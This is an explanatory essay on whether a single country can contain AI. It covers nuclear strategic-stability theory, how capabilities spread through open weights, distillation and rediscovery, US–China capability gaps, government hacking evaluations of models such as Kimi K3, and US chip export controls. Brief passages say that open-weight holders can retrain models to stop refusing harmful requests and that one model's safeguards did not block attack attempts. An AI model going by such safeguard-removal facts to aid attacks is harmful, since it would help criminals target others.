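# Can AI Be Contained Within National Borders? Unilateral Controls, Protectionism and Strategic Stability

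## What would it mean to contain AI within a country's borders?

Containing AI means trying to keep its capabilities or harms on one side of a border. A government may try to stop a rival from getting powerful AI, to keep foreign AI from hurting people at home, or to hold back its own developers. Many researchers and officials doubt that any of this works if one country acts alone. They argue that AI spreads abroad whatever a government does and that its harms also arrive from abroad, so rival powers, above all the United States and China, have to cooperate on safety. Others reply that an imperfect barrier can still be worth having. Both camps borrow ideas and vocabulary from Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons.

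### What there is to contain

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers use chips, data and know-how to produce a set of model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Chips are the easiest ingredient to locate. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, cites a June 2025 finding by the research group Epoch AI that the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, with China second. The paper describes the companies behind the chips, models and cloud services as overwhelmingly American and Chinese, which is fair for models and cloud services but omits Taiwan's role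 in chips. Data and know-how are harder to locate. Much training data comes from the public internet, and researchers spread know-how when they publish or change jobs. Weights normally stay on the developer's own servers, unless the developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

A border stops some of these things much better than others. An advanced chip is a physical object that very few factories can make, while weights are a file. Mustafa Suleyman and Ian Bremmer (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, gave an early example: Llama-1, a language model from Meta, leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. (Suleyman then led the company Inflection AI; Bremmer is a political scientist.)

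### Denial, shielding and restraint

Denial means keeping chips, models or know-how from another country. The clearest example is the American export controls on advanced chips, which require a licence before the chips can be sent to China.

Shielding means protecting one's own territory from AI built or misused abroad. When several governments objected to sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, the company blocked such images only where they are illegal, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The block therefore gave some protection, but only within countries that had a law against the images.

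Restraint means limiting or slowing AI development at home, for example by ordering domestic laboratories to pause training larger models. All three are unilateral when one state acts without the agreement of the states it affects.

Denial, shielding and restraint fail in different ways. Denial fails if the rival smuggles chips or learns to make its own. Shielding can fail even if every domestic company obeys the law, because the attacker is abroad. Restraint fails if developers in other countries continue the work. Evidence that smugglers get chips into China is therefore little help in judging whether a country can protect its hospitals from foreign hackers. Much public argument about "containing AI" switches between the three without distinguishing them.

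"Containment" also has a different sense, which Suleyman popularized. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) borrows the word from George Kennan, the American diplomat who wanted to keep Soviet power behind its borders, but applies it to the technology itself, which Suleyman wants to contain through regulation, technical safety and treaties. He expressly does not mean containing a rival state, and the balance he wants is "not between competing actors but between humans and their tools". Someone can want containment in this sense and oppose chip controls, since keeping a technology in check may require the rival's help.

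### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or enter an arms race. The idea took shape in the United States in the late 1950s, when officials worried that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote a classic statement of the idea in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Schelling recalls in the foreword to Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, that he and Halperin opened their book by writing that the most mischievous thing about the weapons of the day was the enormous advantage they might give to whichever side started a war.

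Crisis stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Suppose, for illustration, that a state rates the harm it would suffer at 0 in peace, 50 in a war it starts and 100 in a war the other side starts. If it thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to attack, striking first looks less harmful than waiting, even to a government that wants peace. Now suppose both sides put their missiles on submarines, where a first strike cannot reach them. The harm from starting a war rises to 95, because the other side will hit back, so striking first looks less harmful only if the state thinks an attack is more than 95 per cent likely. Each side also has less reason to expect an attack, because the other faces the same calculation. That is why Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary of the 1960s, could tell the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union protecting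 its missiles.

Jervis noticed in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this theory left out how a state expects to fare if peace lasts. In the first example, a state that expects to lose 20 even in peace, because it is falling behind for good, would prefer to strike first once it put the chance of being attacked at about 38 per cent, instead of 50. This matters for AI because each power fears that a rival will gain a lead it could never make up.

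Arms-race stability is the absence of a reason to build weapons faster. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) treats it as the same phenomenon as crisis stability, but over a longer period. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he learned in early 1962 that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Acton prefers a narrow definition of strategic stability that covers only changes made out of fear that the other side will use nuclear weapons first. Governments often use the term much more loosely, sometimes to mean good relations in general.

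The most useful part of this literature for the argument about AI is its account of why enemies might cooperate. Schelling (2005) argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, that both superpowers gained from reducing the advantage of striking first, and that this common interest did not depend on trust or good faith. Schelling even thought that pretending to trust each other might hinder cooperation.

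How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some compare sabotaging a rival's AI infrastructure to a first strike, but most avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. The original theory is also disputed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling, finds little historical evidence that arms races or accidents cause wars. Britain and France, for example, ran the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century and did not fight each other. On this view, political disputes cause wars, and weapons programmes mostly reflect those disputes. Acton's answer is that the theory only claimed to explain one way a severe crisis could turn into war. That seems right, but it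 also means that a change in chip policy should not be expected to settle whether the United States and China go to war.

### The argument in five steps

The case against going it alone comes in many versions. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI capabilities spread. Developers abroad copy, buy, steal or rediscover what one country's laboratories can do.
2. Harms cross borders. People in one country can use AI to attack people in another, and the effects of an accident can travel.
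3. So one state cannot secure itself alone, however well it regulates its own companies.
4. Attempts to contain a rival provoke it and split world markets.
5. So rivals should cooperate on AI safety.

The argument's first and fourth steps are in tension. If AI capabilities reach China whatever Washington does, then denial does China little harm and gives it little cause for alarm. Both steps can be partly true, since a government may resent a policy that fails, but the more strongly someone argues for the first step, the weaker the case for the fourth. The conclusion is also weak, because a state that cannot secure itself alone may still have no partner willing to help, in which case an inadequate defence is the best it can get.

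### Who makes the argument

Suleyman and Bremmer gave a strong version of the first three steps. They wrote that climate policy depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, whereas AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because a single dangerous model could do enormous damage anywhere. Economists call this a weakest-link risk. To show how AI spreads, they noted that three years after OpenAI released its GPT-3 model, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. They concluded that the governance of AI "can have no gaps".

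Yet Suleyman and Bremmer did not dismiss denial. They judged that the United States had been far more successful than China at depriving the other of what it needed, especially through chip controls. They thought governments could do little about the spread of models after training, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Their thesis is therefore narrower than the claim that AI cannot be contained. They also wanted Washington and Beijing to apply arms-control methods to chips and data centres, and to work together to stop dangerous systems from spreading to others. But by their own standard, one defector is enough to ruin everything, so a treaty between the United States and China would also fail unless every other capable country and company joined it.

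Chinese officials and scholars rely on the fourth step. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, collected their views in September 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance of AI. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries, which is a complaint about being the target. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, added that the United States would not constrain China's progress, a claim that faces the difficulty about alarm and failure described above.

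China has an obvious interest in this version, and a state newspaper chooses whom it quotes, but that does not make the version wrong. Hatz describes a precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control over dangerous nuclear activities. One study in that review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to cement American dominance. An AI proposal that freezes the present ranking of countries could be rejected for the same reason, even if its sponsors sincerely care about safety.

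The Chatham House version is the most pessimistic about what happens next. Wilkinson and colleagues think the fifth step describes what rivals need but is a poor forecast of what they will do. They agree that the risks are shared, but regard binding coordination as close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China will not accept inspections that expose model weights and training methods. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, much as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety, so they want governments to draft agreements and set up channels in advance.

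### Buying time

The main opposing view accepts that controls do not stop everything but holds that they still delay rivals. A government could use its lead to test its models properly, repair weak points in its networks or negotiate from a stronger position. It could also slow its own development without falling behind. Chen reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, but only to the extent that American firms would keep their lead over China. On this view, a country that wants to slow down also needs to deny its rivals the technology, because without a lead its government would regard slowing down as unilateral disarmament.

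Chips are the strongest support for this view. Several of the works in Hatz compare them to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track, because chips are also tangible and their supply chain has few links to watch. But chips are harder for inspectors to detect because they give off no radiation, and nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of trained weights, which lets other people skip the expensive training. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also covers, notes that Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime atomic bomb project. He expects that even equally strict secrecy around AI would leave rival teams close behind, with very little time for safety work.

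Ord's objection concerns how much time a lead provides, and it does not show that a short lead is useless. Much of the wider dispute likewise depends on the difference between showing that containment is imperfect and showing that it is not worth the trouble. One smuggled chip or stolen file proves that no government can contain AI perfectly, but whether containment is worthwhile depends on its costs and benefits. Suleyman insists that the world has never truly contained nuclear weapons, citing accidents, close calls and new states that want the bomb. Yet no one has used one in war since 1945, only nine states have them, and few people would call the effort to limit their spread a waste.

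Whether partial containment is worthwhile depends partly on which harm a government wants to prevent. If a single copy of a model in the wrong hands is enough to cause a catastrophe, a control that stops nine copies out of ten may only delay it, so the control helps only if defenders use the delay well. But military and economic strength also depend on how much AI a country can run, so a rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips can do less with it.

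## How do AI capabilities reach other countries, and how soon?

The case against unilateral controls starts from the claim that AI capabilities spread. Hardly anyone disputes that now, so the important questions are how they spread and how many months it takes. They spread partly through chips, which Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. They also spread without hardware, when developers publish their weights, train on each other's outputs, steal files, read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, or sometimes work out the same idea independently.

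### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives the model to every country on the same day and cannot take it back. With a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers, the company can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently. Anyone who holds the weights can often retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

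Forbidding a country's companies to publish weights achieves little unless those companies make the best open models, and American companies no longer do. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind the frontier. If the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, people could still have downloaded a better model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks it unlikely that any one jurisdiction can contain open weights, and expects restrictions to push users towards offshore providers and smuggled hardware.

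The Chinese government could do more to close this route but shows no sign of wanting to. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

AI capabilities now spread through open weights mainly from China to other countries, including the United States. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep powerful models away from criminals, but it doesn't explain much about how Chinese laboratories got close to the frontier.

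Downloading a model also gives the user only limited capabilities. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a user needs data-centre hardware or has to pay someone who owns it. But models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its results. Gomes adds that a country can run somebody else's model without having learned to train its own.

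A developer can also withhold some capabilities from a model it releases. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the original's ability. This requires enough of the original's outputs, but not its weights.

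American laboratories and officials accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, an Anthropic model.

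Lambert thinks distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", and that Moonshot solved the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic in the same ways, by working on data, algorithms, model architecture and training tools. Neither side is neutral, since Lambert has built open models and favours them, and Anthropic sells the models it says others copied.

K3's high test scores, which Lambert stresses, do not settle how much distillation contributed to it, because a distilled model would score well too. The release dates are more useful evidence. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, which left little more than five weeks for copying. That might have been enough to polish a nearly finished model, but Moonshot must have designed and mostly trained K3 before Fable 5 came out. This timing problem does not apply to the broader accusation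 about earlier American models. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers, but it is hard to see how it could be the main reason for their progress.

Any company that sells its models probably cannot prevent distillation completely, because an imitator wants the same outputs that customers pay for. Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive by banning suspicious accounts and refusing some kinds of request. They can protect a narrow dangerous skill better than general ability, because they can withhold that skill from ordinary customers entirely.

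### Theft, papers, staff and rediscovery

Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. The developer may not notice, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Unlike a published paper, weights sit on machines that the developer controls, so better security directly reduces the risk. The public accusations against Moonshot that Axios and The Decoder report concern distillation and chips, not stolen weights.

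How much a thief would gain from stealing a closed model depends on how soon an equivalent becomes freely available. If open-weight models match the closed model four months after its release, a thief who steals it on release day gets its capabilities four months sooner. Stealing an unreleased model would gain the thief more time. Raschka points out that laboratories may reach a given score privately before any public model does.

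Published research is much harder to restrict. Lambert gives the example of Gated Delta Networks, a way for models to handle long texts with less computation. Researchers introduced it in late 2024, building on an earlier design called Mamba. Moonshot developed a related method for its Kimi models, and Alibaba adopted one for its Qwen models. By mid-2026, an idea that academics had done much to develop was part of models near the frontier. A government could restrict such papers, but its own researchers and companies rely on them too, and some of the useful ones now come from China.

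Papers leave out a good deal of practical knowledge, such as which training runs failed and why, and people take that with them when they change jobs. A government can refuse visas or forbid certain kinds of employment. It then loses the work of the foreign researchers it turns away, who may well go and do it for a rival. Keeping foreigners out would also do little about teams that formed at home. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, began in 2019 with researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing centre.)

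No law can prevent independent rediscovery. Once one company shows that something works, its competitors know it can be done and is worth funding. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 without publishing the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, a delay that *How far behind are open models?* puts at 4.3 months. Lambert credits DeepSeek with changing direction faster than many American companies, and thinks catching up is generally cheaper than inventing the next big step.

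### Why efficiency gains spread capability

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The first, the access effect, is that a growing number of actors can afford to reach a given level of ability. The second, the performance effect, is that every actor gets more ability out of its existing compute, so those with the most compute still tend to reach new capabilities first.

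*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Moonshot reports a similar rate for its own products. It says that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, though this is the developer's own figure.

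Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. A leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and neither buys more chips.

| Years from now | Compute needed to match today's frontier | Leader's 100 units, in today's terms | Follower's 10 units, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 250 | 25 |
| 2 | 16 | 625 | 63 |
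| 3 | 6.4 | 1,563 | 156 |

The follower can match today's frontier after about two and a half years. By then, the leader's 100 units of compute will do the work that 1,000 do today. In general, the wait is log R / log g years, where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's and g is the factor by which each side's useful compute grows each year.

Real companies also buy more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both sides' stocks grow that fast on top of the efficiency gains, g becomes 6.25 and the delay drops to about 15 months, even though the follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute. So a shorter delay does not by itself show that a follower is catching up, because the delay also shrinks when both sides speed up equally.

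Chinese companies have done better than this arithmetic predicts. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about an eleventh of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. The two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch's index of general ability, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, ordinary efficiency gains over less than six months would not explain the gap in compute. This suggests that Moonshot also benefited from good engineering, the other routes, or both.

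Running a trained model gets cheaper much faster than training one. Gomes cites an Epoch estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Falling prices help a country use a model that someone else has trained, but the hardware for the largest training runs remains concentrated in a few places.

### Four months or eight?

Testers usually measure the gap by scoring a new model and counting how many months earlier a leading model first did as well. Their results still vary a good deal.

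In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Four months seems a reasonable average, though perhaps slightly low. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, scored 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153. Individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

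CAISI (2026) estimated a gap twice as long in the same month. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each test question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It picks the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then reports ability on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

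DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old, while CAISI, a US government body, estimated a lag of eight months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent to GPT-5.5's 100 on a public mathematics test, and 90 to 96 on a public science test. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language (44 to 78), and on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning (46 to 79). Developers can train towards public tests, and two strong models will both score well on an easy test even if one is more capable. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, so its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, even though the US government has an interest in an American lead.

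The gap also depends on the skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was six months behind in overall ability, where it matched an American model from December 2025, and four months behind in hacking, where it matched one from February 2026. When Epoch tested how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

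Chance affects the dates too. *How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances at an early lucky score, which can make the lag of open models look longer than it is.

### Open against closed, China against the United States

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups. CAISI compared China with the United States, whereas Epoch AI got its four-month figure by comparing open models with closed ones. In a separate comparison by country, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

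The gap between open and closed models has to be measured separately from the gap between American and Chinese models, because American companies also publish open models and Chinese companies also keep some of theirs closed. Raschka calculates that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed model when Meta released it in 2024. That made the gap between open and closed models look small, but Llama is American, so its score doesn't show what Chinese laboratories could do. Alibaba has offered some of its strongest Qwen models only through its own service, so they count towards China's ability even though nobody can download them.

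To estimate when criminals anywhere will get a capability, the relevant measure is the gap between open and closed models. The gap between countries is more relevant to the balance between the two governments, although public tests cannot measure either side's unreleased models.

### Kimi K3

Honest assessments of the same model can differ widely, as Kimi K3 shows. Axios declared that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone after K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. Lambert called K3 a true frontier model but put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from the usual estimate of six to nine.

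A week later the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the model's hacking ability with two exercises. In each of the 41 tasks in one exercise, ExploitBench, the model tries to build an attack on a known, real flaw in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. K3 produced no full exploits, while the leading American models succeeded on an average of 20 tasks. With partial credit, K3 scored 32 per cent and the American models scored 76 per cent.

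The other exercise simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finish it six or seven times in ten.

K3 was clearly far behind the American models on exploits. But the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to find the limit of their ability, which an ordinary customer cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so it may be more useful to a criminal than an American model that blocks many such requests. The simulated network also had no defenders, so one success in ten does not show that K3 could break into a well-guarded company.

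Three explanations fit K3's strong general performance and weak performance on exploits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular tests in a way that harmed its ability to generalise. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned mostly from Claude's outputs, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks it. The third and simplest explanation is that exploit development is hard and Moonshot had not worked on it much.

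UK AISI separately estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That estimate did not include K3. Later estimates fall in the same range. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of hacking ability and placed GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai, six to seven months behind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, said that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its figure is in line with the independent ones.

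### After the November releases

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 a few days later. Raschka measured the gap on 3 December using a fixed-scale index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

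The lag was 64 days on the day Moonshot published Kimi's weights. It grew over the following month because the lag increases by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. A figure from release day therefore makes open models look closer than one from just before the next release. The number also changes when the lag is measured by country. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 24 October, so on this index a Chinese company was 53 days behind when its model first became available.

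The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. But Epoch's average lag for open models rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026. The narrowing that UK AISI found in hacking may therefore not hold for other skills.

The difference in ability can grow even if the delay stays constant. The top score among closed models in Epoch's data rose from 150 points in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November. Unless Epoch rescaled the index in between, scores rose about twice as fast in the second period, so a model four months behind now trails by about twice as many points as it would have last winter.

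In the newest hacking test, dated 8 December, UK AISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on one network three times in ten and Mythos 5 twice. That difference could easily be chance. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

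This result counts against The Decoder's theory about K3. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests, so Moonshot is unlikely to have copied these skills from Mythos 5's answers, yet an open model had them within about five months. However, one test involves attacking a whole network, while the other involves writing a browser exploit, which is the skill Moonshot says it trimmed.

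Neither model got through the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had done so a week earlier. Forecasts differ on when open models will follow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

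## How far have chip export controls slowed China?

American export controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have bought, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. One reason is that each version of the controls left a loophole, which Chinese companies used until Washington closed it. The newest version, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the renting of chips in other countries. It is too recent to have had much effect on any model now on the market.

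### Why chips are the easiest input to control

Leading AI chips depend on only a few companies besides Nvidia and TSMC. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor.

A country that lacks any one of these things has trouble making the chip. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that memory makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. A Chinese company that designs a good processor and finds someone to make it still has no product to sell until it gets the memory.

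The United States did not seek China's consent for its export controls, but it has never been able to deny China the technology entirely on its own, because it does not own all these chokepoints. It can reach some foreign companies through its foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Beyond that, it needs allied governments. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, after long talks with Washington, but those controls do not match the American ones exactly. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, an Associated Press report (Tang, 2026), describes Senate proposals to compel both countries to match the American controls.

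### How each rule answered a leak

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send China any chip that both computed very fast and exchanged data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the data link on its chips and selling the modified versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

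A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by dropping the data-link test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less raw speed but plenty of memory. The 2023 changes also required a licence when a company headquartered in China bought through a foreign subsidiary, such as a purchasing office in Singapore.

China could still try to make its own chips with imported parts and machines. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and extended its authority over foreign-made products. By then a processor made by TSMC had been found in a Huawei AI chip, although Huawei was not allowed to use TSMC. A January 2025 rule required chip factories to check more carefully who their customers were. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework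 and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes both this rule and a more ambitious one from the same week, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world.

In May 2025, the Trump administration accidentally reopened an old loophole by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule had restated the requirement about Chinese subsidiaries, and some companies concluded that this requirement had lapsed too. Asia Times quotes Chinese commentary saying that overseas subsidiaries used the ambiguity to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not sell in China. investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) cites an unattributed industry estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips were exported this way.

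On 31 May 2026, after a year of uncertainty, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a licence for advanced chips, as they had since November 2023. The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Data centres could keep using the chips they had already installed.

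In January 2026 the US government eased one control when it began considering licences for sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation older than Blackwell. The rule in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that American customers receive, and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Officials hoped Chinese companies would stay dependent on American designs.

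### The rule of November 2026

These controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that the controls were meant to stop.

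The new rule controls the chips rather than remote access to them, although some summaries say it makes remote access an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that serves certain foreign customers. The rule covers data centres that supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case.

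Under its own terms, the rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, although Tang wrote on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the public can comment until 19 January and that there is a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

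A "significant" volume means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s.

A site with 760 H200s is tiny compared with the clusters leading laboratories use to train their models, which have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. But it could still train a useful model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations for each active parameter and each word fragment of training text. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s would do that in just under two months. A Chinese company with such a site to itself could therefore train something like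 last year's model without anybody needing a licence, but nothing close to this year's.

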